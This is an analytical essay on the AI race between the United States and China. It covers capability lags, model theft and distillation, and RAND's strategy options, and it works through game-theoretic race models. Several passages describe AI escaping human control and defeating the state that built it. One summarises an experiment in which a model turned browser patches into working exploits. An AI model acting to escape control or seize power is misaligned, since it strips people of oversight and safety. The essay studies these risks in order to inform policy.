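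The evidence does not suggest that the leader is pulling far ahead of its rivals. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability after January 2026. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the historical range at 6 to 18 months and describes the gap as stable, although open developers have far smaller budgets. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open models were about 4.4 months behind on the length of task they could complete. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long, an advantage worth paying for but far smaller than a thousandfold one.

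These figures compare released products, but a race to dominance is between the best systems anyone has, released or not. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The real lead is the public lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. If an American company tested a model privately for five months before release, and a Chinese company did so for one month, a public lag of three months would mean a real lead of seven. Outsiders rarely know these delays. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, but neither date shows when Google itself began to use it.

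The comparison between open and closed models is only roughly a comparison between China and the United States, because Ergo is American and a Chinese company could keep its best model closed. Developers can prepare for public tests, which may make followers look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public data and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

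Test scores also don't measure how many chips a country has. If two countries have equally good models but one can run seven times as many copies, that country has seven times the AI workforce. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The American advantage in compute is therefore much easier to see than any advantage in software, and it's harder to copy.

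### Catching up by theft and distillation

A trained model is a very large file, and a rival that steals it gets the leader's results without repeating the work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, on which a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 and could not reach level 4 or 5 with a few months of quick fixes. If so, a government that fears falling far behind could avoid that by stealing the leader's model.

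Theft works less well if progress is fast, because the leader keeps improving after the model is stolen. If capability doubles every month and the thief needs two months to get the model running, the leader will be four times ahead by then. The thief also needs chips to improve the stolen model. In the simple feedback model, a project with the same software as the leader and a seventh of the compute takes seven times as long to complete its next doubling. To stay close, the thief would have to keep stealing from a company that had become more careful, possibly with help from its own AI.

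But even brief success at theft can weaken premise 3, because a leader that plans to disarm its rivals has to know what they have. If it can't rule out that one of them copied its model last month, it can't be confident that the plan will work.

Distillation is a cheaper way to copy a stronger model. A developer sends the model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. This requires only the access any customer can buy, not the original weights. Distillation is one reason catching up may be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner (2025) for a second reason, that extra compute and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader has to spend more on each advance than its followers do.

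A company can prevent distillation by not selling access to its best model, but it would then lose the income that pays for its chips, unless a government or patient investors made up the loss. Selling access therefore brings in money but makes a decisive advantage harder to keep. If a company slowed its public releases, it could be trying to pull ahead in secret, but it might also be acting cautiously or have run into trouble.

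### From software to military power

Even a country with a secure lead in software has to turn it into something that can defeat an army. In *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what the leader would lead in. The United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China had AI at work in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. To turn a better model into drones on the battlefield, someone has to obtain the minerals, make the components, generate the power, train the engineers and transport the finished machines. Bauschard accepts that the United States has to keep pace with China, but he calls the claim that a Chinese lead would bring Chinese domination an "incomplete link chain", a debater's term for an argument with missing steps.

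History gives this objection some support. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Ding and Dafoe (2023) on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a state is rather unlikely to turn advances in AI quickly into military dominance. If military strength depends on large numbers of drones, and progress in robotics stays comparatively slow, better software won't produce them quickly. Mazarr and Agachi likewise expect AI to add to national power through its use in thousands of business, government and military tasks, and think this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim.

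Slow production also reduces the value of being first. Suppose a new weapon takes three years to produce in quantity, and the follower works out the design three months after the leader. Both are building for nearly all of that time, and the side with more factories may finish with more weapons.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI would change industry too, with robots building factories that build more robots. That is possible, but it would be a second explosion, separate from the one in software, and it would require physical construction. Another answer is to rely on weapons that need no factory. If AI could break into an enemy's networks and disable its forces, the leader could skip construction, the slowest step.

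An experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues suggests how difficult it would be to disarm a rival this way. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, the model it placed six to seven months behind the leaders, security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but that had not yet reached users. The model worked out the flaw behind each fix. It then built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer, without human help and for about $1,000 per version of the browser. It succeeded against six recent versions, though the researchers could not get the same result against Chrome. A rival well behind in cyber capability can still do serious damage, and the fixes a leader publishes for its own software can help the rival find flaws to attack.

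Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to turning a lead in AI into power over rivals. An arsenal deters attack if enough of it would survive a first strike to destroy the attacker's cities, which is why states hide some of their missiles in submarines. An attacker would have to destroy or intercept almost all of the warheads. If a country had 300 ready to launch and the attacker stopped 99 percent of them, three would still arrive.

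Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe several ways AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. It might make submarines and missiles much easier to find, and fast autonomous weapons might knock out the command systems a state needs to order a launch. A sufficiently large lead in AI might therefore overcome even a nuclear deterrent. But the defender can also use AI to hide better and spot an attack sooner, and the attacker would have to risk losing its cities on a plan it could never fully rehearse. A rival that saw the strike coming might also attack the leader's data centres first.

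If a nuclear power believes that an opponent could find its missiles, that belief is dangerous even if it is wrong, because it gives the state a reason to keep the missiles ready to launch at short notice and to treat ambiguous warnings as real.

### Whether the winner would hold the prize

All of this assumes, as the dominance doctrine does, that the leader can control its AI. Bauschard points to a tension in Amodei's essay, which warns that AI may escape human control but, when discussing China, assumes the same systems would obey the state.

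Keeping control of the AI would remove only some of the danger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list other catastrophes that could follow even if every system followed instructions. A small group could use AGI to seize power, or an opponent could start a war to prevent its own defeat. People could also keep handing decisions to AI because their competitors were doing so, until nobody could take back control. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain stable.

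It is also unclear who "the winner" would be. Segal observes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the ability to build new models and the knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses lie mainly in private laboratories, which increasingly rival states in power and reach. The lead that strategists attribute to the United States is held by a few companies. Washington would need their cooperation, or control over them, before it could use a decisive advantage against Beijing.

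Supporters of racing can reply that these dangers exist whoever wins, and that a careful winner is better than a careless one. This is a good argument if the careful side has enough time for safety work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that it does. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei believes that companies can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, a lead of three or even seven months is too short for the safety work that is supposed to justify the lead.

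The argument from small probabilities also applies to the risks of hurrying. Anyone who treats a one-in-ten chance that a rival will dominate the world as a reason to hurry must be willing to consider a one-in-ten chance of losing control by hurrying as a reason not to.

### RAND's advice to keep options open

Nobody can settle most of these disputes until AI is much more capable, and by then some options may no longer be available. In September 2026 the research organisation RAND advised the American government to plan on that basis. Its "Freedom of Action" strategy, which Clark summarised in *Import AI 473* (2026), aims to keep the country able to secure a geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives and controls its own future.

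RAND identifies five unknowns: how close AI is to being too dangerous to build, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether anyone can gain a decisive strategic advantage, and whether controls on technology can suppress a rival's programme. It then describes seven strategies that suit different answers. American dominance may be sensible if a decisive advantage is achievable and the United States can keep it. If AI spreads too easily for that, no country will be able to dictate terms to the rest. A global moratorium depends on countries being able to agree on restraint. Under a strategy RAND calls deterrence, the United States would halt its own most advanced work and prevent others from continuing theirs, by destroying their programmes if necessary. This strategy makes sense only if rivals' programmes can be suppressed.

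The other four are joint development with China and other countries, informal coordination combined with preparation for accidents, unrestricted acceleration, and, if everything else fails, isolated settlements where some people could survive.

RAND recommends investing now in measures that would help under several of these strategies. The government would fund safety research, prepare society for disruption, modernise the national security agencies and draw up emergency plans. It would also develop technology to verify agreements and ways to see how advanced other countries' AI is and how much compute they have. Two earlier RAND papers take a similar view. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control alongside AI only if there is enough stability between rival powers to build the necessary institutions.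 *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises against making victory or a slowdown the goal, and recommends concentrating on avoiding a strategic disaster on the way to AGI.

Clark thinks the United States is mostly following the acceleration strategy, and compares it to someone who spends everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes. RAND's alternative avoids risking the country on premise 3 being true, but it will cost a lot of money, and some options expire. A government that waits for better evidence may miss a decisive advantage if only those who start a crash programme early can get one. Waiting could also rule out restraint, if restraint has to begin before AI can improve itself without help. The tools for monitoring compute and verifying agreements are the safest investment, because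 a government needs to know how far ahead it is if it means to race, and whether its rival has stopped if it means to stop.

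## The race as a game

Premise 4 is that rivals who believe in a decisive lead will race and accept extra risks. Its usual defence is that if we don't build it, somebody worse will. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that "somebody" can be DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI or, most often, China, and that the argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Whether it is one depends on what each side stands to gain and lose. Game theory can show what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, but it can't predict what the government will do.

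### One decision, two players

Conitzer's game has two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start RSI. Only a player that starts gets the benefit, which is set at 1. Each RSI process also does damage r to each player, whoever started it. The damage is an expected value, the chance of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. An r of 1.5 could mean a 10 percent chance of a disaster whose harm is 15 times the size of the benefit.

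Suppose that the damage adds up, so that two processes do 2r. If both players start, each gets 1 − 2r. If only one starts, it gets 1 − r and the other gets −r. If neither starts, both get 0. With r at 1/4, the payoffs are as follows (A's comes first in each cell):

| r = 1/4, damage adds up | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 |
| **A refrains** | −1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 |

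If B starts, A gets 1/2 by starting and −1/4 by refraining. If B refrains, A gets 3/4 by starting and 0 by refraining. Starting is better for A in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, and the same is true for B. Both therefore start, and each gets 1/2 rather than the 0 it would get if neither did, so people who think the risk is this small have no reason to regret the race.

| r = 3/4, damage adds up | B starts | B refrains |
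|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A refrains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Starting is still dominant, because a player who starts gets −1/2 instead of −3/4 if the other starts, and 1/4 instead of 0 if the other refrains. But both players now end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Both would benefit from an agreement to refrain, but each would gain 1/4 by breaking it if the other kept it.

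| r = 3/2, damage adds up | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Refraining is the dominant strategy here, because starting brings a player a gain of 1 and a loss of 1.5. A player does better to refrain even if it is certain that its rival will start. Most of the people at a safety meeting that Conitzer attended in October 2026 would have put r higher still. If they are right, and if damage adds up, no player has a selfish reason to start.

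But the damage from separate RSI processes may not add up. Perhaps either all of them would end in catastrophe or none would, and nobody knows which. In that case, a second process adds no danger, because either the first would already destroy everything or both would be harmless.

| r = 3/2, damage does not add up | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
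| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

In this table, A does better to make the same choice as B, so neither choice is dominant. If B starts, the danger exists anyway, and A may as well have the benefit. The game has two equilibria, one where both refrain and one where both start, because in each case neither player would want to change its choice on its own. It is a stag hunt, and the outcome depends on what each player expects of the other. Starting gives A −1/2 whatever B does, while refraining gives it 0 if B refrains and −3/2 if B starts. A should therefore refrain if it thinks the chance that B will start is below one in three.

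Conitzer illustrates this with two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, a single candle will burn down both apartments and everything in them, though the tenants will escape. Someone living there alone would never light one. But if the neighbour lights candles every evening, a tenant is no safer for not lighting any.

It seems crazy to end up in the equilibrium where both tenants light candles, since not lighting them is the obvious default. Conitzer's best explanation is that the tenants drifted into it. They had always lit tiny candles, which did no harm. Then one day they could get only huge ones, and each still expected the other to light them. AI companies are similarly used to competing over ordinary improvements, and might keep competing into RSI without anyone deciding that it still made sense. Conitzer thinks both tenants and companies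 should be able to agree on the safer course once they notice the game has changed.

### When the dangers partly overlap

Conitzer expects the truth to lie somewhere between damage that adds up and damage that doesn't. A small extension, not in his paper, covers the cases in between by having the second RSI process add a fraction k of the damage done by the first. The fraction ranges from 0, where damage doesn't add up at all, to 1, where it adds up fully. When both players start, each gets 1 − r(1 + k).

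If B refrains, A gets 1 − r by starting and 0 by refraining, so it should start if r is below 1. If B starts, A gets 1 − r − kr by starting and −r by refraining, so it should start if kr is below 1. That leaves four possibilities:

| Size of the risk | Result |
|---|---|
| r below 1, r(1 + k) below 1 | Racing is dominant, and both players gain from it |
| r below 1, r(1 + k) above 1 | Racing is dominant, and both lose: a prisoner's dilemma |
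| r above 1, kr below 1 | Stag hunt |
| r above 1, kr above 1 | Restraint is dominant |

With k at 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.5 and 1, and it is never a stag hunt. With k at 0.5, it is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.67 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 2. With k at 0.1, it is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 0.91 and 1, and a stag hunt when r is between 1 and 10. So this simple game is a prisoner's dilemma only for a rather narrow range of beliefs. The risk has to be small enough for a lone player to accept, but large enough that both players are worse off if they both accept it.

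The value of k depends on what causes the danger. If two companies each have an independent 15 percent chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 27.75 percent, so the second company adds 85 percent as much danger as the first. But if the danger is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, both companies would probably fail for the same reason, and k would be close to 0. Removing one company would nearly halve the danger in the first case but hardly change it in the second.

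A low k also explains a result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025). Tan, a finance researcher, models two players who choose when to deploy AGI under the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both. The harm from the catastrophe cancels out of their decision about when to deploy, so a worse catastrophe doesn't make them wait. The same happens in the simple game when k is 0 and B is certain to start. A gets 1 − r by starting and −r by refraining, a difference of 1 whatever the value of r. Tan uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which players rationally deploy even though they expect to lose by it, and finds that the region grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

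*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, as Tan summarises it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from losing control exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a series of games could create conditions for cooperation. These findings don't contradict Tan's, because Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. Abraham and colleagues consider players who can still choose whether to race, and the danger of losing control can deter such players even if it fails to stop a race that has begun.

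### Fear of falling behind

So far, a player that stays out suffers only its share of the damage. According to premise 3, it might also lose its independence. To include this, let d be the extra cost to a player that refrains while its rival starts. With r at 1.5, k at 1 and d at 1, the table becomes:

| r = 1.5, k = 1, d = 1 | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
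| **A refrains** | −2.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Without d, restraint was the dominant strategy. With d, if B starts, A does better to start as well, because −2 is better than −2.5. The fear of falling behind has turned the game into a stag hunt. In general, a player should follow its rival into the race if kr is below 1 + d, so a large enough d can justify joining almost any race, however dangerous.

However, d gives neither player a reason to go first, because A still loses 0.5 by starting if B refrains. Racing becomes dominant again only if a player also gains something from being the only one to start. Suppose a lone starter gets an extra prize of 1 for its power over the other player. Its payoff is then 0.5, which is better than 0, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

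Belief in a decisive strategic advantage can lead to a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, depending on what the two states want. They are in a stag hunt if both mainly want to avoid being dominated, and may be in a prisoner's dilemma if both want to dominate. A state that wants to dominate has good reason to claim that it only fears being dominated.

### How much safety to give up

Companies also choose how carefully to develop AI, and racing tends to make them less careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Testing a model for dangerous abilities is also much less useful if competition keeps the company from stopping when it finds them.

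*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this choice. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

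A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When µ is large, a less capable team can rarely make up the difference by taking more risk.

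In the simplest case, two teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Since they are in the same position, they choose the same safety level, s. Suppose one team considers lowering its s by a tiny amount, ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. A win is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so winning instead of the rival is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is εse/µ.
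- It wins half the time anyway, and a disaster is now more likely by ε whenever it does. The expected loss is ε/2.

The teams have no reason to change their safety level when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = µ/(2e)

If the formula gives a value of s above 1, the teams choose complete safety. With µ and e both at 1, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the danger disappears. With n teams, the formula becomes s = µ/(en), so five teams with µ and e at 1 would accept an 80 percent chance of disaster. Each team wins only a fifth of the time, so its own recklessness seldom affects the outcome.

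The surprising result is about information. If a team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams gamble. They are unlikely to win, so they lose little by making a win more dangerous, and cutting corners is their only chance. If everyone's capability is public, the gap between the best two teams decides how careful the leader can be. Call this gap Δ. To match the leader's score, the second team has to accept a safety level of s − Δ, so that is what winning would be worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). It stops trying to catch up when these are equal:

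s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

At maximum enmity, a leader with a gap of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival would overtake it. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
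| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 50% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 67% |

In every column, the race is safest when the teams have no information about capabilities. In the last column, where skill matters little and the teams are less hostile, public information is safer than private information because a team that knows it is well ahead can take more care.

The formula s = Δ/e supports part of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a lead large enough to "cash in" on safety, and in the model a larger lead does let the leader be more careful. But the lead that matters is over the nearest rival, which for an American company is usually another American company. OpenAI's experience shows how quickly such a lead can disappear.

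Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for rivals to trust one another, so it would be a poor remedy. Knowing that a rival has kept its promise to hold back can end the race. But an inspector who checks the promise may also find out how capable the rival is, and that knowledge can make a close race more reckless.

The model is sensitive to how bad a disaster is. When e is 1, a disaster is no worse for a team than coming second. In another extension that is not in the paper, everyone loses a further amount C if there is a disaster. The loss from cutting safety then becomes ε(1 + C)/2, and the two ignorant teams choose s = µ(1 + C)/(2e). When µ and e are both 1, a C of 1 is enough to make them completely safe.

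A team could also be more hostile than the model allows. Enmity above 1 would mean that it preferred disaster to a rival's victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang about this attitude. During the Cold War some people said "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought the same way about AI might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival.

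### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when it would be in a state's own interest to pause. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables affect the choice:

- Δ, the front-runner's advantage in capability.
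- W, the winner's advantage. If W is 0, the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
- C, the cost of losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is low, the more capable state almost always wins.

A race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and a pause carries none. The 15 percent is a judgement based on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disaster on this scale, while typical estimates for human extinction are about 5 percent. Depending on the four variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

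| World | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, whatever they expect |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races |

The formulas in the paper's appendix show how much depends on C. For two equally capable states, they give these boundaries:

| | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
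|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

A pause is easier to justify when winning brings less benefit or a sprint is less likely to succeed. The numbers look encouraging for a pause, since most people would consider losing human control more than nine times as bad as winning is good.

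Subversion requires a clear front-runner. With W at 1, σ at 0.1, a capability gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the front-runner prefers to pause regardless of what the laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard prefers to race regardless of what the front-runner does, because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. The laggard may therefore race even when the front-runner pauses and both fear the same catastrophe.

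Reading these results as support for a moratorium has two problems. First, the model uses the same 15 percent for the danger of racing and for the speed a state gains by racing. If a government expects the same gain in speed but believes the risk is only 2 percent, the lowest C at which equally matched states could both pause rises from 1.6 to about 18, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Second, a pause in the model doesn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. If both states pause, one of them still wins, but safely, and when W is 1 the other still loses everything. The model therefore compares reckless development with perfectly safe development, and perfect safety may not be possible at any speed.

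Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would be very harmful. They cite researchers' warnings, American opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024. But public concern doesn't always become policy, and Rendall and colleagues find that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

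### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the view of those who favour racing as premises 1 and 3 plus two more assumptions: a country's security depends on who gets the decisive advantage, and a rival is racing or is likely to. On this view the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They then change the payoffs one at a time until it becomes a stag hunt, or trust dilemma:

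| Payoff to a country | It races alone | Neither races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View of those who favour racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the dangers of a mutual race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubt that winning is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the benefits of cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers are meant to show only the order of preference. The first change represents most of the catastrophes people warn about, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma. Someone can agree that a mutual race would be terrible and still want to race, because the choice depends on whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. The second change makes those two outcomes equal, so racing still never does worse than refraining. Only the third change produces a stag hunt. Supporters of racing can therefore accept much of the paper's account of the danger but reject its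 conclusion, if they doubt that cooperation would bring the benefits the paper describes.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) more directly disputes the value of racing alone. It accepts that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about their own survival, but argues that these assumptions make winning dangerous for the winner. An AI that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. For the advantage to be decisive, capability would have to rise very quickly, which is when control would be hardest. The few people in charge of the AI would also have the same power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the United States might lose its democracy even if it won the race. A rival that saw such an AI coming might also go to war to prevent it.

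They give mutual restraint a payoff of 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and refraining while the rival races 0. If p is the chance that the rival will refrain, a country gets 10p on average by refraining and 2p + (1 − p) by racing. Refraining is better if p is above one in nine. With the final payoffs of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, p has to be above one in three. Neither figure is a real estimate, but both illustrate Katzke and Futerman's general point that the more states prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, the less sure they have to be that the other will refrain. Inspections can therefore make restraint the better choice without being perfect.

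In another of their examples, a less reassuring one, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It builds anyway, because it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and it considers that as bad as losing control. To change its mind, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10 percent. If the United States thought its own risk was only 1 percent, the agreement would have to bring that chance below 1 percent. A government that is confident in its own engineers may therefore demand more assurance than any inspection can provide, even if it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

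The trust dilemma also depends on the assumption that states mainly want to survive. If either side values superiority for its own sake, its payoff for racing alone rises and the game can turn back into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei called in 2024 for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He meant this as protection for democracy, but China can't be expected to see a rival's superiority as harmless.

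In a trust dilemma, the most important question is whether the rival is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was no full race to AGI yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between companies and countries, and many frontier models were open-weight. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would be unlikely to do. They also find little sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. Roussel and colleagues note, however, that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This announcement is much stronger evidence of Alibaba's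 intentions than of the Chinese government's.

The expectation of a race can also be self-fulfilling. If the United States races because it expects China to, it gives China a reason to race that it may not have had before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think that no rival is certain to race and that a country can influence its rival's choice. This is a good reply to the claim that the race is inevitable, but it doesn't help a government that has concluded from the evidence that its rival has already started.

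### What the models leave out

In all these games, both players have the same view of the danger. Real players disagree, and may then be playing different games. Suppose k is 0.5, and that A puts r at 0.75 while B puts it at 1.5. A will start whatever B does, because it thinks the risk is worth taking even alone. B would prefer that nobody started, but if A starts, B does better by joining. Both therefore race, and by their own estimates A ends up with about −0.13 and B with −1.25. Trust would not help here, because B is right to expect A to start, but evidence that convinced A that r was above 1 would.

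The problem gets worse with more players. Suppose five companies estimate r at 0.8, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2. The average is 1.4, well above the level at which anyone should go first, but the company with the lowest estimate starts anyway. If k is below 0.5, the other four then do better to follow. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious player decides for everyone. It can happen even if all five are well-meaning and careful, since somebody's estimate has to be the lowest. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects have far too little compute to matter now, but cheaper training could change that.

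Conitzer describes the single decision to start recursive self-improvement as a convenient abstraction, and suggests that people could make it real by agreeing on a clear red line. Without one, companies can hand over research to AI a little at a time, as they are already doing, and rivals can't tell when they started, so broken promises are hard to detect. But a gradual start also has an advantage that the tables don't show, because each side could hold back a little and see whether the other did the same before going further. In a model with many moves, Roussel and colleagues would expect a pause to make sense until further safety work brought less benefit than getting ahead of the rival.

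Each state is also a group of people with different interests rather than a single player. Roussel and colleagues note that an American administration is also competing in the next election, which can reward quick results over the country's long-term interest. Company executives have investors to satisfy. A race can therefore continue even if it is bad for both countries, as long as it is good for the people who make the decisions. The loser might also still build its own superintelligence later, which would add to the danger after the model's game ends.

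Finally, competition could make k larger than 1. Two companies that rush because of each other might do more than twice the damage of one company working calmly. With r at 0.75 and k at 2, a player gains 0.25 if it starts alone, but if its rival has already started, it loses 1.25 by joining and only 0.75 by staying out. Each player wants to start only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses, so a driver wins by convincing the other that he won't swerve.

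## Brinkmanship and preventive attack

An opponent can reasonably doubt a nuclear threat if carrying it out would ruin the state that made it. During the Cold War, the United States threatened to defend West Berlin with nuclear weapons, although a nuclear war would have destroyed American cities too. Drivers in a game of chicken have the same trouble convincing each other that they won't swerve, because a crash would kill them both.

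### Threats that leave something to chance

The American economist Thomas Schelling explained how states can use the danger of nuclear war to put pressure on an opponent in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). No sane government would deliberately start a war that was certain to destroy it, but it might take a step with a small chance of starting one, such as putting its bombers on alert or sending troops into a disputed city. A false alarm or a frightened officer could then start the war. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance". The opponent faces the same danger and has to decide whether the dispute is worth the risk.

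Schelling compared the brink to a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff. A person could slip anywhere on the slope, and it gets steeper further down. If two climbers are roped together, one can frighten the other into giving way by moving a little lower, without threatening to jump.

The political scientist Robert Powell turned the idea into formal models in the late 1980s. Two states take turns, and each can either back down or escalate, which raises the chance that events run out of control. In a simplified version, the risk a state will accept depends on the value of winning, W, the value of backing down, Q, and the value of a disaster, −L. Suppose its rival will give way unless disaster comes first. If the chance of disaster is p, holding firm is worth (1 − p)W − pL on average. The state should hold firm as long as this is more than Q, so the highest risk it will bear is

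p* = (W − Q)/(W + L)

If W is 1, Q is −0.5 and L is 10, then p* is 1.5/11, or about 14 percent. If the state comes to believe that backing down would let its rival dominate it, Q might fall to −1, which would raise p* to 2/11, or about 18 percent.

| What the state believes | W | Q | L | Highest risk it will bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing down is a setback | 1 | −0.5 | 10 | 14% |
| Backing down means domination | 1 | −1 | 10 | 18% |
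| Backing down is a setback, and disaster is ten times worse | 1 | −0.5 | 100 | 1.5% |
| Domination is as bad as disaster | 1 | −10 | 10 | 100% |

The last row represents the attitude of people who said "Better dead than Red". All four figures assume that the rival will eventually give way. If the state in the first row thinks it has only an even chance of winning, and would otherwise have to back down later, its limit falls to about 7 percent.

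If each state knew how much risk the other would accept, the one willing to accept less would give way at once, and neither would run any risk. In Powell's models, a crisis continues because neither side knows this, and the more determined side doesn't always win. When fear of domination raises the risk each state will accept from 14 to 18 percent, neither gains an advantage, but they may run a greater risk before one of them backs down.

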